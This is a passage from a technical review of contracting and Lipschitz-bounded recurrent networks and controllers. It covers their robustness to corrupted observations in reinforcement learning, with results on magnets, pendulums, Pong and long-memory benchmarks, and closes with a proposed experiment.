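In a nonlinear environment the action no longer cancels from the estimation error. If the policy observes the full state without error, the surprise is exactly the last disturbance and the equivalence still holds, but this assumption rules out corrupted observations. For partial observations, *Learning Over Contracting and Lipschitz Closed-Loops for Partially-Observed Nonlinear Systems (Extended Version)* (Barbara, Wang and Manchester, 2023) proves a weaker version. If nothing unknown disturbs the environment, any two runs of the loop converge geometrically, but the overshoot also depends on the observer's initial error, so two runs may differ by a large amount for a while even if their environments and policies start close together.

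Persistent unknown disturbances break this guarantee. *React to Surprises* gives a counterexample in which every part is contracting and has a finite gain:

$$x_{t+1} = 0.5\,|x_t| + a_t + w_t, \qquad \hat x_{t+1} = 0.5\,|\hat x_t| + a_t, \qquad a_t = \min(2.5 - 5s_t,\ 0), \qquad s_t = x_t - \hat x_t.$$

Suppose an unknown wind pushes with $w_t = 2$ at every step. If the run starts at $x = 0$ and $\hat x = -1$, the state settles at −1.44. If it starts at $x = -1$ and $\hat x = 0$, the state settles into a cycle through about 6.3, −0.9 and −9.3.

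One corrupted observation can move the loop from one of these behaviours to the other. If the state is at rest at −1.44 and the sensor reads 1 too low for a single step, the action for that step becomes 0 instead of −4.17, and the loop moves into the cycle and stays there. The policy's correction has no memory, the observer forgets at a rate of 0.5, and so does the environment by itself. The permanent memory of the false reading comes from the loop between the policy and the environment, just as the T-maze policy remembered a cue through its own actions.

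Two runs of such a loop cannot drift arbitrarily far apart, however. Let $d_t$ collect the unknown pushes and sensor errors at step $t$. The estimation error obeys

$$\|e_t\| \;\le\; K_o\lambda_o^t\,\|e_0\| + \frac{K_o\sqrt{\gamma_o^2+1}}{1-\lambda_o}\,\max_{i<t}\|d_i\|,$$

where $K_o$, $\lambda_o$ and $\gamma_o$ are the observer's overshoot constant, contraction rate and gain. The bound does not depend on the actions, so $Q$ receives bounded surprises whatever it does. *React to Surprises* derives from it that any two runs end up within a tube around each other, with a radius proportional to the largest unknown disturbance. For a faulty sensor in an otherwise undisturbed environment, the tube closes after the fault ends and the loop recovers completely. In a steady wind it need not close.

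A designer can restore full contraction by limiting the gain of $Q$ with a small-gain condition. This is less restrictive than limiting a policy that reads the sensor directly. The relevant environment gain is now the one from the correction to the surprises, which is small if the observer predicts the effect of the corrections well. Filters can also allow a large gain at some frequencies and a small one at others.

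### Reinforcement learning experiments

Barbara and colleagues tested Youla-RENs in 2023 on two simulated machines with hidden states. The first uses an electromagnet to hold a steel ball 5 cm from its reference point, and the policy receives the ball's position and the coil current but not the ball's speed. The second balances a pendulum on a rotating arm, and the policy receives only the two angles. Episodes lasted 100 steps, and the researchers trained six copies of each policy. They compared the Youla-RENs with an LSTM that adds its output to the same base controller but reads the sensors directly, and with a model predictive controller, which plans ahead using a model of the machine.

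All the learned policies that had a base controller clearly improved on it, and the best matched the model predictive controller. The Youla-REN had a lower cost than the LSTM on the magnet, and the LSTM was slightly better on the pendulum. Policies without a base controller needed many more training rounds and ended up worse than the base controllers. The costs appear only as curves, so these comparisons have no exact figures.

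They then attacked the sensor readings, computing the worst perturbation over windows of 10 steps. They looked for the smallest attack that moved the ball more than 1 cm or the pendulum more than 30° on average. On the pendulum, the base controller and the LSTM were highly sensitive. Youla-RENs with a prescribed gain limit withstood larger attacks but had a higher cost without an attack. The tightest limits did not help, and on the pendulum a policy with a limit of 25 was less robust than one with a looser limit. Lowering the network's gain therefore does not always make the loop safer.

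The experiments in *React to Surprises* concern stability more than attacks. In one task, the objective penalizes only the force the policy uses, with a heavy penalty above a threshold. Without a stability requirement, a policy could minimize the penalty by doing nothing, but the system would become unstable. The Youla-REN reduced the penalty well below that of the base controller and kept the loop stable, although the objective had no term for stability.

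Another task is a classic problem in which the best linear controller is nearly unstable. The baseline was a REN that reads the sensor directly and adds its output to the base controller's. Its policies never reached the optimal cost, and some became unstable during training. Others looked better than the base controller over the length of a training episode but diverged in longer tests. The Youla-RENs came close to the optimum and stayed stable throughout training. Both policies contain the same kind of contracting network, so the difference comes from the network's input.

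In the last task, the controller balances a 10-metre pole on a cart. The pole's mass is uncertain, between 0.14 and 0.35 kg. The observer uses a mass of 0.2 kg, so its predictions are wrong for most poles and the corrections do influence the surprises. Here the Youla-REN needed a small-gain limit. It remained stable for every mass, and its cost was close to that of a steady linear controller given the true mass. An LSTM added to the base controller did well for most masses but became unstable for light poles in tests eight times as long as training. LSTMs and feedforward networks without a base controller did not reliably find a stabilizing policy, even after a search over learning rates.

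In this task, the small-gain condition also restricted a network that reads the sensor directly much more than it restricted the Youla-REN. The gain limit was 0.15 after a filter for the direct network, and 1.7 for the Youla-REN after a filter of the same shape that amplifies 20 times as much. The Youla-REN could therefore react more than 200 times as strongly at every frequency with the same guarantee. Replacing it with the direct network sharply reduced performance. Removing the filter or replacing the REN with a linear system also worsened performance.

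All of this requires a stabilizing controller and a good observer before training starts, which in practice requires a good model of the environment. Training also used gradients computed through the simulated dynamics. The tasks have at most four state variables, and the policies received numerical observations rather than images.

### Less sensitive policies without memory

Barbara, Wang and Manchester (2024), in *On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks*, tested whether limiting the policy's sensitivity helps without any model of the environment. Their policies have no hidden state, so a false reading can persist only through the environment. On a task where the policy has to swing a pendulum upright, a network with a Lipschitz constant of at most 4 earned a reward of −157, and an unrestricted network earned −153. When readings arrived 0.1 seconds late, or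 under an attack of size 0.11 per step, the restricted network still kept the pendulum upright but the unrestricted one failed. A limit of 3 hurt performance, because the best policy for this task has sharp changes in its action.

The second test was the video game Pong, where the policy sees images and the best possible score is 21. The goal was to find the smallest perturbation that makes each policy lose.

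| Policy | Certified Lipschitz limit | Score without attack | Random noise needed to beat it | Attack needed, Euclidean norm | Attack needed, maximum norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | none | 20.1 | 18.7 | 19.5 | 0.38 |
| Spectral normalization | 10 | −19.4 | – | – | – |
| Spectral normalization | 100 | 14.8 | 21.5 | 21.3 | 0.49 |
| Sandwich layers | 100 | 20.2 | 20.1 | 43.3 | 0.63 |
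| Sandwich layers | 10 | 19.5 | 35.0 | over 200 | 2.08 |
| Sandwich layers | 5 | 17.5 | 33.4 | 183 | 2.01 |

Spectral normalization divides each layer's weights by their spectral norm. This gives a loose bound, so a network with a certified limit of 10 had a measured sensitivity of only 2.78 and never learned to win. Sandwich layers are parameterized directly and also account for the slope limits of the activations. With a limit of 10, they lowered the policy's score by less than one point, and a Euclidean-norm attack had to be more than ten times as large to beat it as to beat the standard network, whose sensitivity was at least 738.

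These results were measured under the attacks that Barbara and colleagues tried. The certified limit bounds how much a perturbation changes each action for a given image, but it does not bound the score, because a changed action leads to different images.

### Learning a metric for the whole loop

One can also train a metric that shows the loop to be contracting, instead of building stability into the policy. *ContractionPPO* (Zinage, Harutyunyan and colleagues, 2026) trains a policy for a four-legged robot with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, alongside a network that outputs a positive definite matrix $M(x)$ for every state. If $V = \delta x^\top M(x)\,\delta x$ is the squared length of a small displacement $\delta x$, the loop contracts when $\dot V \le -\alpha V$ everywhere. Training adds a penalty unless a measured version of this condition holds with a set margin.

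The metric network receives the simulator's full state, including the position and velocity of the robot's body, which the real robot cannot measure. The policy uses only the robot's own sensors and runs on the hardware without the metric network. The method needs neither an observer nor a stabilizing controller. In a handstand test on a platform, the robot stayed near its starting point under this policy but left the area under three others trained with the same reward, including plain PPO.

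The guarantee is less direct than a Youla-REN's. A penalty discourages violations at the states visited in training, and Zinage and colleagues rely on Lipschitz bounds for the networks and the dynamics to extend the result to other states. The measured condition also compares the robot with a reference that includes the joint positions the policy requests. Two runs with different sensor readings have different references, so following them closely does not by itself make the runs converge. The paper's equations describe a policy that maps the current observation to an action. For a recurrent policy, a single metric would have to cover both the environment's state and the hidden state.

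Cho, Tsukamoto and Tran (2025), in *Contraction-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Nonlinear Control with Statistical Robustness*, train a policy with a reward that depends on the distance to a reference path, measured in a learned metric. They first learn a model of the robot's dynamics, then train the policy together with a metric generator. They prove that the optimal policy for this reward makes runs converge, and that a suitable discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count, makes the convergence exponential. They tested the method on simulated systems ranging from a car with 4 state variables to a quadrotor with 10, and on a wheeled robot, a flying robot and a six-legged robot.

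Cho and colleagues criticize an earlier method for adding a contraction penalty to PPO without showing that maximizing the combined reward produces a contracting policy. Their own theorem applies to the optimal policy, which training only approximates. Their policy also receives the full state and the reference path, so the theory does not cover corrupted or missing observations.

### How much reward a faulty sensor can cost

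For environments with finitely many states, one can bound the total reward directly, without asking whether any state converges. Kraske and colleagues fix a policy and ask how far the probabilities of the sensor's readings can move from their nominal values before the policy's expected reward falls below a chosen threshold. The policy is a finite-state controller, so the closed loop is a Markov chain, a process whose next state depends only on the current one. Each state of the chain pairs an environment state with a node of the policy's memory.

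The worst-case reward cannot rise as the permitted deviation $\delta$ grows, so the method repeatedly bisects an interval for $\delta$ and computes the worst case at each midpoint. If the error may depend on the history, each computation takes polynomial time, because it is enough to let the error depend on the current memory node. If the error must be the same at all times, the computation can take exponential time. The implementations handle problems with tens of thousands of states.

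In the T-maze, the answer depends strongly on how the policy writes to its memory. Suppose 100 blank readings follow the cue, and the controller remembers the latest cue it has read. In the worst case, each reading is replaced by the opposite cue with probability $\delta$, and the agent turns correctly with probability $(1-\delta)^{101}$. To keep this above 0.9, $\delta$ must stay below about 0.001. A controller that stores only the first reading still turns correctly with probability 0.9 when $\delta = 0.1$. Neither controller forgets its cue, so contraction does not explain the difference.

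The analysis needs a complete model of the environment. Kraske and colleagues define the controller's memory update only for readings that can occur under the nominal model, so the analysis covers a false cue in the corridor only if the designer has specified a response to it. They contrast their problem with work by Demirci and others, who bound the loss of a policy designed on an approximate model by the distance between the approximate and true probabilities. Both kinds of result concern the expected reward, which can stay above a threshold even if a rare false reading ruins the rest of an episode.

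## Results on tasks that need memory

Contraction makes it hard for a network to retain information over long delays, but many benchmark tasks have short delays or tolerate some forgetting. In published comparisons, the performance loss from a stability guarantee ranges from none to over a third more bits per character in one language model. In some, the guarantee made training easier. Nearly all the comparisons used only clean inputs.

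### Language, music and flight enquiries

In 2019, Miller and Hardt published an early comparison on four tasks. Two are language modelling, in which the network predicts the next word of Wikipedia articles (Wikitext-2) or the next character of newspaper text (Penn Treebank). In the third, it predicts which piano keys sound next in 382 chorales by Bach. In the fourth, it labels the words of a flight enquiry, for example marking "Boston" as the departure city.

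For each task, they tuned the training settings for an unconstrained tanh network and an unconstrained LSTM, each with one recurrent layer. They then retrained each network with the same settings, using the projection described earlier to make the weights satisfy a contraction condition after every gradient step. This favours the unconstrained networks, because the settings were not tuned for the stable ones.

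| Task and measure | Better score | Tanh, unconstrained | Tanh, stable | LSTM, unconstrained | LSTM, stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bach chorales, negative log-likelihood | lower | 8.9 | 8.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| Flight enquiries, F1 score | higher | 94.7 | 94.7 | 95.1 | 94.6 |
| Wikitext-2, perplexity | lower | 146.7 | 143.5 | 95.7 | 113.2 |
| Penn Treebank, bits per character | lower | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 1.9 |

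The stable tanh networks performed almost as well as the unconstrained ones, and slightly better on Wikitext-2. The stable LSTM did worse than the unconstrained one only on the language tasks. A perplexity of 95.7 means that the network is as uncertain as if it were choosing among about 96 equally likely words, so a rise to 113.2 adds about 0.24 bits per word. On Penn Treebank, the stable LSTM did no better than the stable tanh network, so its gates didn't help there.

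All the stable networks provably contract. The LSTM does so because the projection also bounds its inputs. For the tanh network, the projection only pushes the singular values below 1, so the certified rate may be anywhere below 1. The scores were measured on clean test data.

Miller and Hardt argue that stability itself does not cause the language gap. Their main evidence is the test described earlier, in which the hidden states of trained LSTMs moved closer together over blocks of about 80 to 100 steps on real text. They add that gradients with respect to distant inputs vanish in the unconstrained networks too, and that longer context windows soon stop improving the predictions. If the unconstrained LSTM also forgets on real text, its advantage can't come from memory that never fades. The gap could instead come from the particular stability condition they imposed, which leaves an LSTM with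 a long-lived cell almost no feedback into its gates.

This argument is plausible but incomplete. A distance that shrinks over 80 steps may shrink very little. If each block of 80 steps multiplied it by 0.9, a difference would take more than 500 steps to halve. Training an LSTM under a looser contraction condition, to see whether it reaches a perplexity of 95.7, would test the argument directly.

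Miller and Hardt also cite experiments by Laurent and von Brecht, in which an LSTM's states converged after about 70 steps, but only on sequences from the data. Neither result covers readings from a faulty sensor.

Instability helped in one case. When Miller and Hardt trained unconstrained networks on short windows of the chorales, the best one could stretch the distance between two hidden states by a factor of about 3.5 in one step, and it predicted the music better than networks trained on longer windows. With longer windows, the factor fell to about 1.5 and the advantage disappeared. They explain that exploding gradients do less harm on short sequences.

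### Images one pixel at a time

A network that classifies an image after receiving it one pixel at a time has to retain information for longer. In *RNNs of RNNs*, Kozachkov and colleagues tested their networks, which are built from small contracting parts, on such tasks. Sequential MNIST presents handwritten digits of 784 pixels. The permuted version presents the same pixels in a fixed random order, which scatters the useful ones over the whole sequence. Sequential CIFAR-10 presents photographs of 1,024 pixels.

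Their best design, the Sparse Combo Net, has 16 parts of 32 units each. The weights within each part are random, and only about 3.3% are nonzero. Training adjusts only the input layer, the output layer, and the connections between parts. The scores are the best test accuracies reported for each network.

| Network | Claims a stability guarantee | Parameters | Digits | Permuted digits | Photographs |
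|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | no | 68,000 | 97.3% | 92.7% | 59.7% |
| Sparse Combo Net | yes | 130,000 | 99.04% | 96.94% | 65.72% |
| Lipschitz RNN | yes | 134,000 | 99.4% | 96.3% | 64.2% |
| Transformer | no | 500,000 | 98.9% | 97.9% | 62.2% |
| S4, a stack of linear recurrences | no | 7.9 million | 99.63% | 98.7% | 91.13% |

The Sparse Combo Net beat the LSTM on all three tasks, but it had about twice as many parameters. The result was repeatable, with ten runs on the photographs averaging 64.72%. A version that also trains the weights inside the parts did worse, levelling off at about 95% on permuted digits.

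The contraction guarantee also seems to have helped training. When Kozachkov and colleagues trained the connections between a network's 24 parts without constraints, accuracy on permuted digits fell from 96.7% to 47.0%. Each part still contracted on its own, so the drop presumably came from feedback between the parts that made the whole network unstable.

The proof covers the network's equations in continuous time, and the step length of the computer version matters, as the earlier example with a limit of 0.02 showed. The published results include accuracy scores but no contraction rate and no test under attack. To classify permuted digits this well, a network probably has to use pixels that are hundreds of steps old, which requires a contraction rate close to 1, a large overshoot or a very sensitive readout. Accuracy alone therefore doesn't show how fast the network would recover from a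 false pixel.

### How close to 1 the eigenvalues must be

The linear recurrent unit (LRU), whose formula keeps every eigenvalue below 1 in absolute value, does almost as well as S4 on a colour version of the photograph task, so S4's lead on the photographs is not a general advantage of unstable recurrences over stable ones. In *Resurrecting Recurrent Neural Networks for Long Sequences*, Orvieto, Smith and colleagues (2023) built the LRU in steps and measured what each change contributed on the Long Range Arena, a set of benchmarks for long sequences. They used six layers with nonlinear functions between them. The table gives test accuracy on three of the tasks: the colour photographs, ListOps (evaluating nested operations on lists of digits) and Pathfinder (deciding whether a path joins two points in an image).

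| Recurrence | Photographs | ListOps | Pathfinder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, full matrix | 72.2% | 50.4% | no better than chance |
| Diagonal, size and angle of each eigenvalue trained separately | 85.4% | 60.5% | 65.4% |
| The same, with eigenvalues kept below 1 | 87.2% | 59.4% | 93.5% |
| The same, with a tuned starting range for the eigenvalues | 88.1% | 59.4% | 94.4% |
| Complete LRU | 89.0% | 60.2% | 95.1% |
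| S4D, a diagonal version of S4 | 91.5% | 60.2% | 94.2% |

Enforcing stability raised accuracy on Pathfinder by 28 percentage points and lowered it by one point on ListOps. The constraint helps on Pathfinder because tasks that need memory require eigenvalues close to 1, where an unconstrained network easily becomes unstable during training. On the photographs, performance without the constraint began to fall once the largest starting eigenvalue exceeded 0.9. With the constraint, Orvieto and colleagues could raise that eigenvalue to 0.99, and accuracy improved.

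PathX, a version of Pathfinder with about 16,000 steps, is the hardest task in the set. To learn it, the LRU also needed a scaled-down input to each state entry and eigenvalues that started with small angles. It then reached 94.2% accuracy, against 97.5% for S4D. To illustrate memory over 16,000 steps, the LRU paper plots a recurrence whose eigenvalues have absolute value 0.99995.

These sizes determine how long a corrupted reading can last. Each layer contracts with $K=1$ at the rate of its largest eigenvalue. At the start of training, the LRU multiplies the input to an entry with eigenvalue size $\lambda$ by $\sqrt{1-\lambda^2}$, so the earlier ceiling for a sustained perturbation of size $\varepsilon$ becomes

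$$\frac{\sqrt{1-\lambda^2}}{1-\lambda}\,\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{1+\lambda}{1-\lambda}}\;\varepsilon.$$

| $\lambda$ | Steps for an error to halve | Share left after 1,024 steps | Ceiling under a sustained perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 | practically none | 4.4 $\varepsilon$ |
| 0.99 | 69 | 0.003% | 14 $\varepsilon$ |
| 0.99995 | about 13,900 | 95% | 200 $\varepsilon$ |

The scaling only slows the growth of the ceiling, whereas the factor $1-\lambda$ in a running average would stop it. The scaling was designed to keep the hidden state at a steady size when inputs are random, but a persistent error in one direction adds up faster than random inputs do. Training can also change the scaling and the eigenvalues later.

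The complete network is not guaranteed to contract, even though its layers do. Orvieto and colleagues place gated linear units between the recurrences, so, as in the earlier stack with a gate, no single overshoot constant holds unless the signals inside the network are bounded. The benchmark measures accuracy on clean sequences.

### How much an agent should remember

How fast an agent should forget depends on how quickly old observations become outdated. *Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026) makes this precise for environments with finitely many states. The paper studies recurrences that track the logarithm of the belief, which is the probability of each state given the history.

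Suppose first that the environment moves between its states in a fixed cycle or stays where it is. The exact update is then linear:

$$w_k = P\,w_{k-1} + \log(E^\top y_k),$$

where $y_k$ is the observation, $E$ holds the probability of each observation in each state, and $P$ is a permutation matrix, which only reorders the entries of $w$. All the eigenvalues of $P$ have absolute value 1. Two copies with the same observations stay equally far apart forever, so the exact memory does not contract.

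If random jumps of small probability, of order $\varepsilon$, interrupt the cycle, Zhao and colleagues use a filter with forgetting instead:

$$w_k = (1-\delta)\,P\,w_{k-1} + \delta\,\log(E^\top y_k).$$

Because a permutation preserves lengths, this filter contracts with $K=1$ and $\lambda = 1-\delta$. They prove that, with a suitable $\delta$, its error rate in identifying the current state is of order $\varepsilon\log(1/\varepsilon)$, the same order as the best nonlinear filter's. The eigenvalues have to be closer to the unit circle when the environment is less random. When the agent's actions affect the transitions, the matrix $P$ depends on the action. Two copies of the filter then contract toward each other only if they receive the same actions as well as the same observations.

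In a small example, a hidden switch points left or right, and each sensor reading is correct with probability 0.9, so one reading shifts the difference between the two log-probabilities by $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$. After 100 readings of "left", the summing filter, which is exact if the switch never moves, needs more than 100 readings of "right" to favor right. A filter with $\delta = 0.1$ favors right at the seventh such reading, and one with $\delta = 0.01$ at the 49th. The faster filter is better if the switch has moved, but seven false readings from a broken sensor are enough to mislead it.

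The T-maze is the extreme case because the cue stays valid for the whole episode. The best memory for this task would keep the cue without any decay, so a contraction rate below 1 gives up some memory for the sake of robustness or training. In a task where the relevant facts change often, a contracting policy may perform as well as one that doesn't contract.

### Agents with frozen memory

The best-known test of memory in agents is *POPGym* (2023) by Morad and colleagues, which compares 13 memory models on 15 partially observable environments, each with at least three difficulty settings. According to *Recurrent Action Transformer with Memory* (2023), a GRU trained with PPO did best in the original comparison. A GRU's design does not guarantee that it contracts. The same is true of the LSTMs, GRUs, transformers and bistable cells that Ni, Lambrechts, De Geeter and their colleagues tested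 on T-mazes.

Some recent agents have a guarantee almost by accident. In *Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?*, Wang, He and Jin (2026) asked whether an agent needs to train its recurrent network. They froze a GRU or an LRU with random weights and trained only the layers around it. This removed between 47% and 70% of the trainable parameters, depending on the network and the training algorithm.

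They tested these agents on 18 POPGym environments, on continuous control, on tasks with image observations, and on MemoryChain, where the agent has to recall a cue from the start of an episode. The frozen networks recalled cues over hundreds of steps and matched the trained ones on most tasks, with modest losses on a few. Wang and colleagues also mention an earlier result in which frozen networks failed three tasks that required counting or accumulating evidence.

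The frozen LRU provably contracts at the rate of its largest eigenvalue. Since the weights never change, the designer knows this rate before training and needs no projection or penalty. To recall cues over hundreds of steps, the rate has to be close to 1 or the readout has to amplify a weak signal. At $\lambda = 0.99$, only 5% of a cue remains after 300 steps, compared with 74% at 0.999.

Freezing a GRU gives no such guarantee. Wang and colleagues construct one with two units. One unit forgets its starting value at a rate of 0.5. The other follows

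$$w_{t+1} = \tfrac12 w_t + \tfrac12\tanh(2w_t)$$

whatever the observations are, and has the same stable values of ±0.9575 as the earlier bistable cell. Two copies can therefore differ forever in the second unit. A readout that uses only the first unit forgets anyway, so the output can lose old errors even if the hidden state does not. Training does not ensure that the readout ignores such a unit, however. The study's five research questions cover recall, three kinds of control task and which parts to train, and none concerns corrupted observations.

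Frozen memory also avoids a training problem that can look like forgetting, because no gradient has to travel back through the frozen network. *Streaming Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability with Real-Time Recurrent Learning* (2026) compares agents on MemoryChain with delays from 2 to 128 steps. Agents that computed gradients only one step back struggled with even moderately long delays, and replacing the GRU with another recurrent unit made no difference. A contracting policy that fails on a long delay may likewise fail because of its training algorithm.

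### Reservoirs on four memory tasks

McKee (2024), in *Reservoir Computing for Fast, Simplified Reinforcement Learning on Memory Tasks*, compared echo state networks with a plain recurrent network, a GRU and an LSTM, all trained with the same algorithm. One of the echo state networks connected mainly neighbouring units. McKee ran each agent eight times on each task.

In the simplest task, the agent reports whether the symbol from two steps ago matches the one from four steps ago. The gated networks needed about 50,000 episodes to learn it, while the echo state networks and the plain network needed about 5,000. McKee suggests that a gated network first has to learn what to store, whereas an echo state network holds traces of all recent inputs from the start. In a task where the agent had to discover and repeat a rewarded sequence of actions, the echo state networks and the plain network took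 about 40,000 episodes and the gated networks about 80,000.

The third task is a bandit problem, in which the agent has to infer from experience which of two choices is rewarded more often. All the networks with memory learned it, and the locally connected reservoir learned fastest. In the last task, the agent has to find a hidden reward on a small grid and return to it from different starting points. The ordinary reservoir and the gated networks reached the same score as the locally connected reservoir but took about twice as long. The plain network did no better than an agent without memory.

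These reservoirs are not contracting. McKee scaled their recurrent weights to a spectral radius of exactly 1 and set the biases to zero. If every input is 0, a hidden state of 0 stays at 0, and the weight matrix determines how small errors around it evolve. Since that matrix has an eigenvalue of absolute value 1, some errors do not shrink at any geometric rate. With nonzero inputs, the units operate where tanh is flatter and errors may fade, but the design does not guarantee a minimum rate. Even a spectral radius below 1 would not have guaranteed contraction, as the earlier two-unit example showed. The experiments measured learning speed and reward without corrupting the observations.

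### Games where a short memory helps

A long memory does not help in every control task. Tumma, Lechner and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Low-Rank and Sparse Recurrent Connectivity for Robust Closed-Loop Control*, trained networks offline to imitate an expert player, then let them act on their own in the Atari games Seaquest and Alien and in the HalfCheetah simulation. They point out that successful agents in Atari games often see only the last few frames. A network with a long memory may learn accidental patterns from much earlier in the expert's play.

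They varied the rank and sparsity of the recurrent weights. A low-rank matrix can change the hidden state in only a few directions, and a sparse matrix has many entries fixed at zero. They applied both to plain recurrent networks, LSTMs, GRUs and closed-form continuous-time networks (CfCs), which use a learned gate to blend the outputs of two recurrent networks.

In Seaquest under normal conditions, the best agents were CfCs and LSTMs with high rank and few zeros. LSTMs also kept their performance when most of their recurrent weights were zero. Sparsity shortens memory, and Tumma and colleagues attribute this result to the LSTMs' long memory. They measured the product of successive Jacobians, which also controls how errors fade, and found that it decayed over successive steps much faster in CfCs than in LSTMs.

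They then tested the agents under five shifts in the game's conditions that were absent from training. CfCs with low rank and few zeros did best. CfCs also had the smallest spectral norms in their recurrent weights, which fits the idea that networks are more robust when they amplify errors less.

Reducing the rank and increasing the sparsity both lowered the spectral radius and the spectral norm of the trained weights, but only reducing the rank improved performance under shifts. Tumma and colleagues attribute the difference to the singular values below the largest. These fall off quickly in a low-rank matrix, so an error spreads in few directions, whereas sparsity makes them more equal. The largest one-step amplification alone therefore does not predict robustness.

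None of these networks provably contracts. A spectral norm below 1 would prove contraction for a plain tanh network, but the design does not enforce one. In a gated network, the norm of one weight matrix does not bound the whole update. Tumma and colleagues found that the gradients decayed in the runs they measured, which does not guarantee that they decay in other runs. The shifts were changes in conditions, not perturbations computed to harm the agent, so an adversary could reduce performance much more.

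### The missing experiment

No published test appears to use a recurrent equilibrium network (REN) or an R2DN as the policy in a long-memory benchmark for agents. Barbara and colleagues tested both networks on pixel sequences, and used RENs inside controllers for magnets and pendulums, where the policy needs to estimate speeds but not to recall a distant cue. The F-16 experiments vary the gain limit rather than the delay. Nobody seems to have measured, in one experiment, both how far back a certified policy can remember and how well it withstands corruption while doing so.

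Such an experiment would vary the delay and the certified contraction rate and record the return under attack. MemoryChain offers delays from 2 to 128 steps, and the REN construction lets the designer fix the rate before training, for example at 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999. In MemoryChain, the agent's actions don't affect the observations until the final decision, so the policy's own guarantee applies without any assumption about the closed loop, as long as the policy doesn't take its previous actions as input.

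The earlier analysis of a faded cue gives a baseline for the results. For the one-state network $h_{t+1} = \lambda h_t + o_t$ with a cue of size 1 and a readout that uses only the sign of the hidden state, the largest sustained perturbation that cannot change the decision is:

| Delay | $\lambda = 0.9$ | $\lambda = 0.99$ | $\lambda = 0.999$ | Summing network, not contracting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
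| 8 | 0.070 | 0.107 | 0.111 | 0.111 |
| 32 | 0.0035 | 0.026 | 0.030 | 0.030 |
| 128 | 0.0000001 | 0.0038 | 0.0073 | 0.0078 |

A trained REN could do much better than this baseline, because its activations can filter out small readings before they reach the hidden state. It could also do worse, if gradients that shrink with the delay prevent it from finding the cue. Scores without attack would distinguish these cases, since a policy that never learned the task also fails on clean observations.

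The contraction rate $\lambda$ alone would not be a fair measure of forgetting, because a REN with $\lambda = 0.9$ may act like a shift register, with a large overshoot constant $K$ that lets it hold the cue for a hundred steps. The experiment should therefore also compute $K$ from the trained weights and report the guaranteed recovery time after a pulse.

Each trained policy would be tested against pulses at different points in the delay, sustained perturbations, and perturbations with a fixed total budget, all computed against that policy. These attacks give only an upper bound on the worst-case return. The margin rule for recurrent policies gives a lower bound by certifying the episodes in which no permitted perturbation can change the final action. A frozen LRU, an unconstrained GRU and a bistable cell would be useful comparisons. The bistable cell described earlier withstands sustained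 perturbations below 0.45 at any delay, so a contracting policy would have to come close to that figure to be the better choice on this task. Newer collections of memory tasks, such as the one in *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade* (2025), could then extend the test to tasks in which the cue changes during an episode, where a memory that always keeps its first cue should lose its advantage.
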